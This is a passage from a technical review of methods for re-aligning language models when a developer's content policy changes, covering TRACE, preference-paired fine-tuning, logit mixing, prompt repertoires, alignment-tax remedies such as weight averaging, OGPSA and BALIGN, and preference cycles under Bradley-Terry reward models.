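$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{invert}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_r)-\rho(y_c)]\big).$$

The loss starts at 0.69. If training raises the probability of the advice from 5% to 20% and lowers the probability of the refusal from 95% to 47.5%, the loss falls to 0.43. The model would still refuse more than twice as often as it gave this advice, so it would need further training.

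The refusal paired with the suggestion to drink belongs in the punish set. TRACE applies the NPO loss to both answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{punish}} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\rho(y_c)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\rho(y_r)\big).$$

Halving the probability of both answers lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.19, but it doesn't teach the model what a good answer would be. TRACE can do this with a correction, which is a compliant answer written by another language model. The DPO loss then trains the model to prefer the correction to the old refusal. In the first version of the paper, TRACE used these corrections without human checks, and the released code offers them as a variant.

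For the retain set, take a request for the lethal dose of a medication, with a refusal as the chosen answer and the dose as the rejected one. The new policy leaves this preference alone. TRACE measures the KL divergence of the model in training from the reference model along the text of the refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This loss is zero at the start and grows if the update makes the model less likely to produce the refusal. Unlike DPO on a replayed pair, it only preserves the model's earlier behavior.

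### Weighting pairs by gradient agreement

Some conflicting pairs do more than others to move the model towards the new policy. To find them, TRACE builds a small "gold" batch of about 100 pairs, with roughly a third from each set, and computes the gradient of the preference loss on it. It then takes the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the loss on each conflicting pair. As in the test for gradient interference, a positive value means training on the pair should also lower the loss on the gold batch.

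Suppose the gold gradient is $(1, 0)$ and three conflicting pairs have gradients $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.2, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The dot products are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5. On the project page for the revised version, Sen Sharma and colleagues set negative values to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The first version weighted only the punish set and allowed negative weights, which would have trained the model towards answers it was supposed to drop. The full loss is now

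$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRACE}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{invert, punish}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i+\alpha\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{retain}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain},j},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the protection for old behaviour.

TRACE's weights are rough approximations. An exact calculation would account for the curvature of the loss, but that takes too much computation for a large model, so TRACE assumes the same curvature in every direction. It also computes the weights only once, before training starts. For the punish pairs in the gold batch, it picks the "better" answer at random from all the compliant answers in the dataset, so a question about anxiety might be paired with a refusal to help with piracy.

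A policy revision often loosens one rule and tightens another. If most of the conflicts come from the loosened rule, pairs about the tightened one may have gradients that point in the opposite direction, and TRACE would give those pairs no weight.

### How well TRACE works

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with two datasets. One of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, is a public set of comparisons covering 19 categories of harm. Their new policy for this dataset ranks the categories in four tiers, makes exceptions for contexts such as education and therapy, and adds requirements such as acknowledging uncertainty.

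In the second dataset, SynthValueBench, the effect of the policy change on each pair is known by design. For each of 30,000 prompts, GPT-4o wrote one answer that followed a four-rule policy and one that broke it. The new policy keeps the rules on financial crime and intellectual property. It reverses the rule against personal attacks, so that the model gives sharp, even confrontational criticism on request. It also extends the ban on medical advice to any discussion of alternative medicine.

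Human judges saw anonymous answers from three models and picked the one that best followed the policy.

| Comparison | PKU-SafeRLHF | SynthValueBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred TRACE to U2A | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| Preferred full retraining to TRACE | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Preferred full retraining to U2A | 87.1% | 92.4% |

TRACE clearly beat unlearning but lost to full retraining about two times in three. The paper's first version describes this test inconsistently. In one passage, the researchers started with models trained on the new policy and realigned them to the old one, but in another, the judges chose the answer that best followed the new policy.

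In the released code, GPT-4o rather than human annotators relabels the old pairs for full retraining, just as it sorts them for TRACE. The comparison therefore can't show how TRACE would do against a model trained on new human judgments. A developer could also retrain fully this way without hiring annotators.

The next table gives the results of the automatic tests. The four benchmark results are for PKU-SafeRLHF, and the two attack results are for both datasets together. Lower is better for the attacks.

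| Test | Before the update | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that comply with the new policy | – | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| GSM8K | 70.4 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Successful attacks, request hidden in fiction | – | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Successful attacks, instruction not to refuse | – | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

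The first version listed full retraining at 100% compliance, apparently by definition, which made TRACE look 30 points worse than full retraining. A later version gives full retraining a measured score of 73.8%, which reduces the gap to under 4 points. Human judges still preferred full retraining by a wide margin, perhaps because a compliance score doesn't measure how good a passing answer is.

TRACE was much less robust than full retraining. When an attacker wrapped a harmful request in a fictional story, TRACE failed in 27.3% of cases, more than twice as often as full retraining and slightly more often than U2A. Yet a caption in the first version described TRACE as almost as robust as full retraining. The repository for the revised version repeats the figures without that description. TRACE's score also fell by 3.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. That drop is larger than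 the reported margins of error, although scores on the other benchmarks barely changed.

Removing parts of the method from the Llama model on PKU-SafeRLHF gives an idea of what each contributes.

| Version | Compliant answers | MMLU | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 70.7% | 70.2 | 27.3% |
| NPO on every pair, no sorting | 58.1% | 70.2 | 24.6% |
| Equal weights | 62.8% | 69.5 | 32.1% |
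| No protection for retained pairs | 71.5% | 64.1 | 29.8% |

Sorting the pairs matters most for compliance. Without it, TRACE is little better than U2A. The retain set lowers compliance by less than a point and prevents a 6-point drop on MMLU. Sorting also appears to make the attack slightly more successful, possibly because a model that has only learned to suppress answers refuses more often.

More data also helped. Llama complied in 55.9% of cases when trained on 5,000 pairs and in 70.7% when trained on 20,000. Ordinary DPO on the judge's labels reached only 52.2% with all 20,000 pairs.

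### When the judge misreads the policy

TRACE depends entirely on the judge's verdicts. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the labels. With 20% wrong, compliance fell from 70.2% to 61.5% under TRACE and from 73.8% to 62.4% under full retraining. TRACE with these faulty labels still did better than U2A with perfect ones.

Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, because the correct labels outnumber them on every topic. A judge that misunderstands a rule makes the same mistake every time. If it counted breathing exercises as forbidden medical advice, for example, every pair of a refusal and supportive advice would go into the punish set, and TRACE would suppress the advice that the policy was meant to allow. The compliance score would not reveal the problem, because the same judge, GPT-4o, also grades the final answers. Only the human comparisons provide an independent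 check, but the methods they compare all rely on that judge.

Real policies are easy to misread. The new policy for PKU-SafeRLHF allows some content in an educational context, but only if the exception is "genuinely applicable". In one sample conversation, a user asked how to break into a university's grading system without being traced, adding that it was a final project for a cybersecurity class. The realigned model declined to help with the attack and described lawful ways to study the subject, but a judge could reasonably have interpreted the exception differently.

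The model also makes a smaller mistake in one sample, where it uses an internal policy code that no user would know. Its answer about civil disobedience mentions the risk of disrupting "public order (S15)", where S15 is the policy's code for social disruption. The model may have learned this from corrections written by a language model that had the policy in its prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues warn that machine-written corrections can introduce artefacts.

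TRACE also needs the original comparisons, which not every developer has. In their conference slides, Sen Sharma and colleagues argue against reconstructing the old preferences by sampling the model's answers, because a sample is only noisy evidence of what shaped the model. Even with the original data, TRACE has no comparisons to invert when a new rule covers a subject that nobody compared before. These tests also do not measure whether the retrained model extends the change consistently to related cases, for instance from anxiety to grief.

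### Changing back

A company may want to restore an old policy, for example after a court overturns a regulation. It could reload the old weights, but would lose every other improvement made since then. It could also run TRACE again with the old policy as the target, but this would require another round of training and introduce another set of errors from the judge.

Repeatedly reversing a model's training may leave residual effects. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Huang et al., 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four safety-aligned models by making the models unsafe and then safe again. DPO was the best at restoring safety, but it made the models less useful in general. Effects of earlier training remained after several rounds in opposite directions.

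The alternative is to keep both behaviours available and choose between them when the model is in use.

### Training on both sides of a conflict

If the old rule on mental health still applies to children, it would be a mistake to overwrite the refusal or to train the model on both the refusal and the new answer without specifying who is asking.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, avoid contradictory labels by stating the preference in the prompt. Each training example contains one scenario $x$, two opposed preferences $p^+$ and $p^-$, and a suitable answer for each. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning (PFT), minimises

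$$\lambda_+\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x,p^+)\big]+\lambda_-\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x,p^-)\big],$$

so that both answers contribute to every update. The weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are normally equal.

PFT was tested on 4,652 everyday dilemmas, which GPT-4o wrote around four conflicts, including risk-taking versus caution. The model had to pick an option that matched the stated preference. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B.

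| Training | First preference stated | Opposite preference stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the first preference | 85.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the opposite preference | 33.7% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning on both | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| PFT | 88.3% | 81.8% |

Training on only one side made the model worse at the other than it was before training, because it learned to give one kind of answer whatever the prompt asked for. Training on both sides fixed most of this problem, even without PFT.

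PFT's further advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on both sides, averaged over the two preferences, was 2 points with Llama 3.1 8B, 5 points with Qwen 3B and 15 points with Qwen 7B. The two approaches minimise the same total loss when the sides have equal weight. Wang and colleagues point out that alternating between the sides makes the result depend on their order. But this effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, which was 0.00005, so it seems too small to explain the 15-point gap.

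After PFT, one line of text can change which preference the model follows, without retraining. The model can also infer the preference from a few of a user's past choices. The abstract reports a 44.76% improvement in fit to individual users, but the results section gives the same number as an accuracy, so it may not be an improvement. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.3 points.

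The switch works only for preferences the developer anticipated before training. Wang and colleagues studied a handful of two-sided conflicts and did not follow any preference over time. Keeping a withdrawn behaviour available is also risky if anyone can trigger it with a prompt. Another of the study's datasets pairs accuracy with willingness to fabricate, and a model that learns both sides gets better at fabricating on request.

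### Adjusting how strongly a model is aligned

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, treat alignment as a matter of degree. They start with two models, one from before an alignment step and one from after it. At each token, both models produce a list of scores, called logits, for the possible next tokens. The method mixes them:

$$h = \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

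Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the earlier model and setting it to 1 gives the aligned one. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them. The mixture approximates what RLHF would have produced with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$.

Suppose the earlier model refuses the anxiety question 95% of the time and the aligned one gives advice 95% of the time. If the choice depended on a single token, the model would give advice 50% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$, 81% at 0.75 and 99.7% at 1.5. An intermediate setting makes sense for qualities that come in degrees, such as length or warmth, but makes little sense for a rule, because a model that refuses half the people who ask about anxiety follows neither policy.

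Developers can build a chosen setting into a new model by training it with the mixture as its teacher. Zhu and colleagues did this to shorten the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their aligned model was a version that already reasoned more briefly. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the new model used 37% fewer tokens than the original and solved more problems. A second pass raised the reduction to 55%, with about the same accuracy as the original. After a third pass, accuracy on one mathematics competition fell from 29% to 15%. Each run took only 200 training steps, but a different setting requires another run.

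Zhu and colleagues copy the model's bottom layer and train only the copy, which leaves the choice open until the model is in use. Each input passes through both the original layer and the copy, and the two outputs go separately through the rest of the network. The model then mixes the two resulting sets of logits. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B after DPO training on general preferences. Arena-Hard is the percentage of comparisons won against a fixed opponent, and the other columns are ratings out of 10 for the first and second answers in a conversation.

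| $\lambda$ | Arena-Hard | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 |

Stronger alignment improved first answers but made second answers worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the training data, which contained only single exchanges. They describe the decline as general, but the two Llama models gave better second answers at every alignment setting above 0 than at 0.

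This is the most completely reversible of the methods. The original layers never change, so setting $\lambda$ to 0 restores the old model exactly. However, the method doubles the memory the model needs for the conversation so far and makes the model slower to run. Changing $\lambda$ also affects everything the copy has learned, so a developer could not use it to bring back the old rule on mental health while keeping a new one on privacy, unless each rule had its own copy.

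### Keeping changeable rules in text

A company can also leave the weights unchanged and put the changeable part of its policy in the prompt. OpenAI did this as a stopgap when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

Rewriting a prompt can also make a model worse at earlier tasks. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) studied methods in which a language model automatically improves a prompt by rewriting it after seeing its mistakes. They taught Qwen3-8B to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method that kept rewriting one prompt lost 25 points on finance during the biology stage because the new instructions had replaced the ones that finance depended on.

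The paper's own method, EFRE, keeps up to 50 prompts. A rewritten prompt has to do better on the new examples and keep at least 90% of its score on the last 20 examples that it handled successfully. If it fails the second condition, EFRE tries to adapt one of the other prompts, and if none works, it writes a new one. When a question arrives, a language model chooses which prompt to use.

EFRE lost only 1.6 points on finance. Its final average over the three tasks was 63.1%, compared with 55.6% for GRPO, which changes the weights. However, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the prompts in this version. When Qwen wrote its own, the average was 58.8%, almost the same as the best method that trained the weights. Requiring a prompt to keep its full score on old examples, rather than 90% of it, made the system learn less and, surprisingly, forget more.

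Text is practical for a policy that changes often because people can read it, edit one rule and restore the old wording later. It can also remain useful when the model is replaced. Prompts developed for Qwen scored 67.1% when used with Luna, close to the 69.0% that Luna reached with its own. Liu and colleagues put the training cost at about $19, compared with $151 for GRPO, but their accounting leaves out the charge for text sent to Luna.

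The model is more expensive to run because each question requires an extra step to choose a prompt. The choice is also sometimes wrong. Always choosing the best available prompt would have raised the gain on biology from 19.5 to 24.4 points. A wrong choice could lead a model with separate prompts for adults and children to give a child advice meant for adults.

Liu and colleagues tested EFRE on skills, and it would need changes to handle a reversed rule. The saved examples for the mental-health prompt would be refusals that were scored as correct under the old policy. A rewrite that allowed supportive advice would fail the check against these examples, so EFRE would keep the old prompt and write a second one. Both rules would then be active, and the answer would depend on which one the model selected. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the old prompt and its examples by hand.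 That is much easier than removing a preference from the weights, but the weights would still hold any refusals the model learned in training, and the new prompt may not always override them.

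## How can general abilities be protected during repeated alignment?

When Sen Sharma and colleagues realigned models with TRACE, scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 3 points, although the new policy was unrelated to that skill. One such drop may not matter much, but ten updates to the same model could lower scores far more.

### Measuring the alignment tax

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax as the average drop in scores on general benchmarks. (*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a similar name for side effects on a model's other values.) Some abilities drop much more than others, which the average doesn't show. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, DPO on about 44,000 helpfulness pairs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over five tests by 5.4 points. Instruction-following fell by 9.9 points, school mathematics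 by 8.6, and general knowledge by 2.6.

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) found an even wider spread after training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on preferences about company filings. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting three facts from a passage, by 3.5 points at writing a structured request to a software tool, and by 30 points at sorting questions under one of five labels. The average loss was 11 points, which is not close to the loss on any one task. Most of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers, which may be why accuracy fell most on the task that calls for a single label.

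Scoring errors can also look like a loss of ability. Partway through Yuan's training, accuracy on extraction was 62% under a strict scorer, because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting both forms raised the figure to 99%. Formatting marks had caused the same kind of error in the 2023 tests of programs written by GPT-4.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an ability survived because a test too small to detect a loss showed no significant difference. Yuan instead required the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie within 5 points of zero. Extraction met this standard, but the tool requests did not. Even this standard is loose for a long series of updates, because a model could lose 4 points in each of ten updates, pass every time and end up 40 points worse. Developers therefore need to compare each version with the original model as well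 as with its predecessor.

### Does the tax add up?

There is a mathematical reason to expect some accumulation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, studied safety training that removes any direct conflict with a model's reasoning ability at each step. They prove that the total loss of reasoning performance is then at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t}\eta_t^2\,\lVert d_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $d_t$ is the direction of step $t$, and $L$ limits the curvature. If $L = 4$ and each step moves the weights by 0.01, one step can cost up to 0.0002 and a thousand steps up to 0.2. The limit keeps growing with every further update. It is only a limit, though, since steps may partly cancel and later training may restore what earlier training damaged.

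The alignment tax can grow within a single run. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, aligned OpenLLaMA 3B and tested it throughout training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

Evidence from training in separate stages is less clear. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models for safety using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, DPO alone, and the two in sequence. The table shows their scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

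| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SFT alone | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| DPO alone | 41.2 | 63.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 43.3 | 51.9 |

Qwen lost 12.4 points after both stages, more than the 8.1-point total from the two stages run separately. Llama lost 24.0 points after both, far less than the 36.3-point total of its separate losses (10.2 and 26.1). Adding up the losses from single updates would therefore have mispredicted the combined loss for both models. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 2 points at most after both stages.

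A longer series of preference training did no visible harm in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026), which put four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters through five to eight stages of about 1,000 pairs each. General performance was 2.56% higher at the end than at the start. But the four benchmarks tested knowledge, common sense and understanding of context, not mathematics, programming or instruction-following, where other studies found large losses. The starting models were also unusual, because Saha and colleagues had first fine-tuned them on harmful answers to remove their existing safety training.

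In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), repeated DPO lowered a Mistral model's average over six benchmarks only slightly, from 54.6 to 54.3, but its school mathematics score fell by 3.8 points and its truthfulness score rose by 4.3. The kind of training matters too. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a model learned new facts through continued pretraining and then went through a preference stage, with replay. The preference stage caused only about a ninth of the total loss on general benchmarks.

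In all of this work, the preference target stayed the same or the developers trained towards it only once, so none of these studies tracks general ability through a long series of updates to a changing target. Li and colleagues trained on six sets of preferences in a row, but they used backward transfer to measure how well the model kept those preferences, not its ability at mathematics or programming. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports a similar gap in the reverse problem, where successive rounds of ordinary training wear down a model's safety.

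### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin and colleagues made the first broad comparison of remedies covered here, and the simplest one won. They kept the weights from before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and mixed them with the weights from after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

If a weight rose from 1 to 2 during alignment, $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 1.5. Developers can try many values of $\alpha$ without training again.

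The alternatives included stopping early, penalising movement of the weights, training only a small adapter, and penalising changes in the model's outputs. All of them reduced the loss of ability but also lowered the reward. Averaging preserved more ability at almost any given level of reward. It also beat replay on two of three groups of benchmarks, even when the researchers replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as they had alignment data. The replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, too little to represent everything the model had learned.

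Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which each network relies on several weak features, any of which may fail. Two networks that learned similar tasks often rely on different features, so averaging the networks combines these features and makes it less likely that all of them fail together. When the tasks have nothing in common, the features for one don't help with the other, and averaging brings no such benefit.

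This suggests that averaging should help most in a network's early layers, which represent words and other basic patterns that every language task needs. The researchers tested this by dividing the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first block improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks.

Heterogeneous model averaging gives each block its own ratio. It fixes the mean of the ratios and searches for the combination with the highest reward. With a mean of 0.3, for example, the three blocks might get 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Fixing the mean keeps the overall tax roughly constant while the reward improves. Using six or nine blocks gave slightly worse results than three, probably because the extra freedom let the search overfit to the reward.

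On Zephyr 7B, a model aligned with DPO, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. Lin and colleagues recommend a mean ratio of 0.2. By their formula, the aligned model would contribute only a fifth of the final weights. That is surprisingly little for a model that loses no alignment, so the published ratio may be reversed.

Averaging looks less impressive on newer models. In experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, it recovered about two thirds of the instruction-following ability that Llama 3.1 8B had lost during SFT for safety. But it also erased about half of the improvement on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests.

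Over several updates, the effect of averaging depends on which old weights are used. If a developer always averages with the previous version, each update keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight change, and the model can still drift far from the original. Always averaging with the original model instead shrinks the earlier updates again in every round. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight changes from one update fall to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth of their original size over three rounds, unless later training renews them. Preferences that still hold could therefore fade even if they don't conflict with the new ones.

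### Removing the conflicting part of each gradient

Orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which Sun, Zhang and colleagues released in February 2026, changes each training step instead of the finished model. It addresses gradient interference, where a step that improves the new objective increases the loss on an old one.

In the earlier example, with an old gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a new gradient of $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, a step of size 0.1 lowered the new loss by about 0.1 but raised the old one. OGPSA subtracts the part of the new gradient that lies along the old one:

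$$(-0.6,\,0.8)-(-0.6)\,(1,0) = (0,\,0.8).$$

The dot product with the old gradient is now zero, so to first order the step leaves the old loss unchanged. Learning is slower, with the new loss falling by about 0.064 instead of 0.1. Curvature can still increase the old loss. If the old loss has a curvature of 4 along the second weight, moving that weight by 0.08 raises the old loss by about 0.013.

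A real model has many abilities to protect. OGPSA computes a gradient for each of several small reference datasets and turns them into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $U$. It then removes everything that lies along any of them:

$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g).$$

The main experiments used only two directions, one from 200 examples of helpful answers and one from 200 of truthful answers. The results depended on what the directions covered. After DPO with the helpfulness direction alone, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, little better than the 1.6% it scored without protection. With both directions it scored 3.4%, about the same as before alignment.

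Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples, then ran four safety tests and six tests of general ability. The general tests covered knowledge, science questions, instruction-following, helpfulness and robustness to altered inputs. The table gives plain averages of the models' scores after SFT followed by DPO.

| Training | Llama, safety | Llama, general | Qwen, safety | Qwen, general |
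|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| No protection | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Weight averaging | 72.7 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| Replay of 10,000 general examples | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

OGPSA cut the loss of general ability from 6.3 to 1.4 points on Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 on Qwen, with almost no loss of safety. Averaging and replay preserved about as much general ability but made the models less safe. OGPSA's protection was uneven, since Qwen's MMLU score was lower with it (70.6) than without it (72.1).

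These averages are more informative than the paper's headline "average gain", which rises from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. The headline figure averages percentage changes, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. Llama started at 1.9% on SimpleQA, then scored 0.3% without protection and 3.3% with OGPSA. That difference is large enough to account for the whole improvement in Llama's average gain.

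OGPSA adds a moderate amount of training time. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without protection, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. OGPSA processed only 11% more text than plain SFT, and most of the extra time presumably goes to recomputing the protected directions, which happens every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO. Recomputing is necessary because the directions go out of date as the weights change. When the researchers computed them only once, Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was no better than without protection.

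OGPSA may not work for the reason its inventors give. When Bhandari and colleagues measured gradients for successive preferences, they found them almost at right angles, which would leave a projection with little to remove. However, they did not compare safety gradients with those for general ability, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues leave measuring the conflict between the two to future work. OGPSA also raised Qwen's StrongREJECT score after DPO from 63.6 to 72.6, an improvement in safety that protecting other abilities does not explain.

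Like LifeAlign's projection of finished updates, OGPSA weakens changes that would help both objectives. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, avoids this by projecting only when the dot product is negative. Removing that step lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a mathematics test from 93.1 to 90.6. The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated, but the same model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 before alignment to 33.7 after it, even with the projection.

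### Choosing preference pairs that do less damage

BALIGN, the method in *Preference Data Selection*, leaves the training algorithm alone and trains on fewer pairs. The paper, from August 2026, sets the alignment tax, which it calls forgetting ($F$), against the alignment gain:

$$R(\pi_\theta) = A(\pi_\theta)-A(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $A$ is the share of unseen preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. A good selection of pairs makes $R-F$ as large as possible.

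BALIGN gives each pair a risk score with three parts:

- **Reference margin.** This is the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under the model before training. A large positive margin means the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a large negative one means that learning it would take a big change. For Llama, positive margins count three times as much as negative ones.
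- **Length difference.** When one answer is much longer, length can dominate the training signal.
- **Similarity to general text.** BALIGN compares the words in the prompt and chosen answer with those in a sample of general-ability data. Pairs with similar vocabulary turned out to teach the preference less well.

The method scales each part of the score to between 0 and 1 and adds the parts together, giving similarity double weight for Qwen. It then keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals, or about 2,200 pairs for the helpfulness data. Scoring takes at most one pass through the model and no training.

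To check each of the three parts, the researchers ranked the data by that part alone, split it into five equal groups and trained a model on each group. When they ranked by margin, forgetting rose from 0.1 points in the group with the smallest margins to 3.5 in the group with the largest. When they ranked by length, it rose from 0.4 to 2.2 points. Similarity had no clear effect on forgetting, but the alignment gain fell from 3.8 to 1.7 points as similarity increased.

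The next table shows forgetting followed by alignment gain, in points, for models trained on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

| Model and preference | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.4 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 3.2 | 0.9 / 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.4 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 0.9 / 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 3.4 |
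| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.5 / 8.1 | 0.7 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

Much of the protection comes from training on less data. Training on a random 5% of the data prevented more than half of the forgetting in every row, and nearly all of what BALIGN prevented for Llama on harmlessness. BALIGN's clearer advantage over random selection is that the model still learns the preference, and learns it slightly better than from the full dataset. The researchers tuned the settings on held-out questions from the same benchmarks they used for testing, so the method may protect other abilities less well.

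They also varied $\beta$, the strength of DPO's pull towards the reference model, from 0.01 to 0.5. Lower values generally increased both alignment and forgetting, and higher values generally reduced both. BALIGN had a better trade-off than the other pair-selection methods across this range, and the default of 0.1 gave a good balance. A developer can therefore use $\beta$ to choose how much ability to risk for a given preference.

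BALIGN, like the gradient-based selection that Bach and colleagues tested, could discard the pairs that a policy reversal depends on. For example, if the model refuses to discuss anxiety, a pair that favours a long supportive reply over a short refusal is likely to have a large negative margin and a large length difference.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra work | Longest series tested |
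|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | The weights from before alignment | A search for the mixing ratio | SFT, then DPO |
| OGPSA | A few hundred examples of the abilities to protect, and their gradients | 61% more training time in SFT | SFT, then DPO |
| BALIGN | A large set of pairs to choose from, and a sample of general text | One pass through the pairs | One update |

The two-stage tests used the same safety data in both stages, so none of these methods has been tested on a sequence of different preference targets. BALIGN chooses data before training, OGPSA corrects steps during training, and averaging adjusts the weights afterwards. A developer could therefore combine them, but these studies did not test a combination.

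These methods would probably behave differently over many updates. OGPSA recomputes its directions from the current model, so it protects the abilities that remain but cannot recover those an earlier update destroyed. BALIGN can only reduce the loss of ability in the next update. Averaging with the original weights could restore lost abilities, but it would also restore some of the old refusals.

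## Does a model remain logically consistent when some of its preferences change?

A model can keep its general abilities through an update and still end up with preferences that contradict each other. Changing one preference often has consequences for others, and the new training data rarely cover them all.

Suppose the anxiety question has three possible answers. Answer A declines to help but refers the user to a professional, answer B only declines, and answer C gives supportive advice. Under the old policy, annotators preferred A to B because a referral is better than nothing, and B to C because the policy banned advice. After the policy changes, they compare only A and C, and prefer C.

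These preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking satisfies all three, so the model must drop at least one old preference. Someone who knew the reasons for the preferences would drop B over C, which depended on the ban, and keep A over B, so the right order is now C, A, B.

### What a single reward score does with a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so the fitted scores can never contain a cycle, however contradictory the data. If the new comparison has weight $w$ and each old one has weight 1, training maximises

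$$\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\log\sigma(r_B-r_C)+w\log\sigma(r_C-r_A).$$

With $w = 1$, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. With $w = 2$, C scores about 0.42 higher than B, and B about 0.42 higher than A. The table shows the resulting probabilities, along with a third case in which annotators also compare C with B under the new policy.

| Training data | C beats A | A beats B | B beats C |
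|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New comparison counts twice | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Equal weights, with C over B added | 60% | 60% | 30% |

In the first case, no preference remains. In the second, the ranking is C, B, A, which overturns two preferences that nobody withdrew. One of them was out of date, but the other was the preference for including a referral. A discount that halves the weight of the old data has the same effect. DPO has the same limitation because it also implies one score for each answer to a prompt.

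A developer who searched the fitted scores for cycles would find none, because the conflict shows up as lost or reversed judgments. In the third case, the extra comparison restores the right order by cancelling the old preference for B over C.

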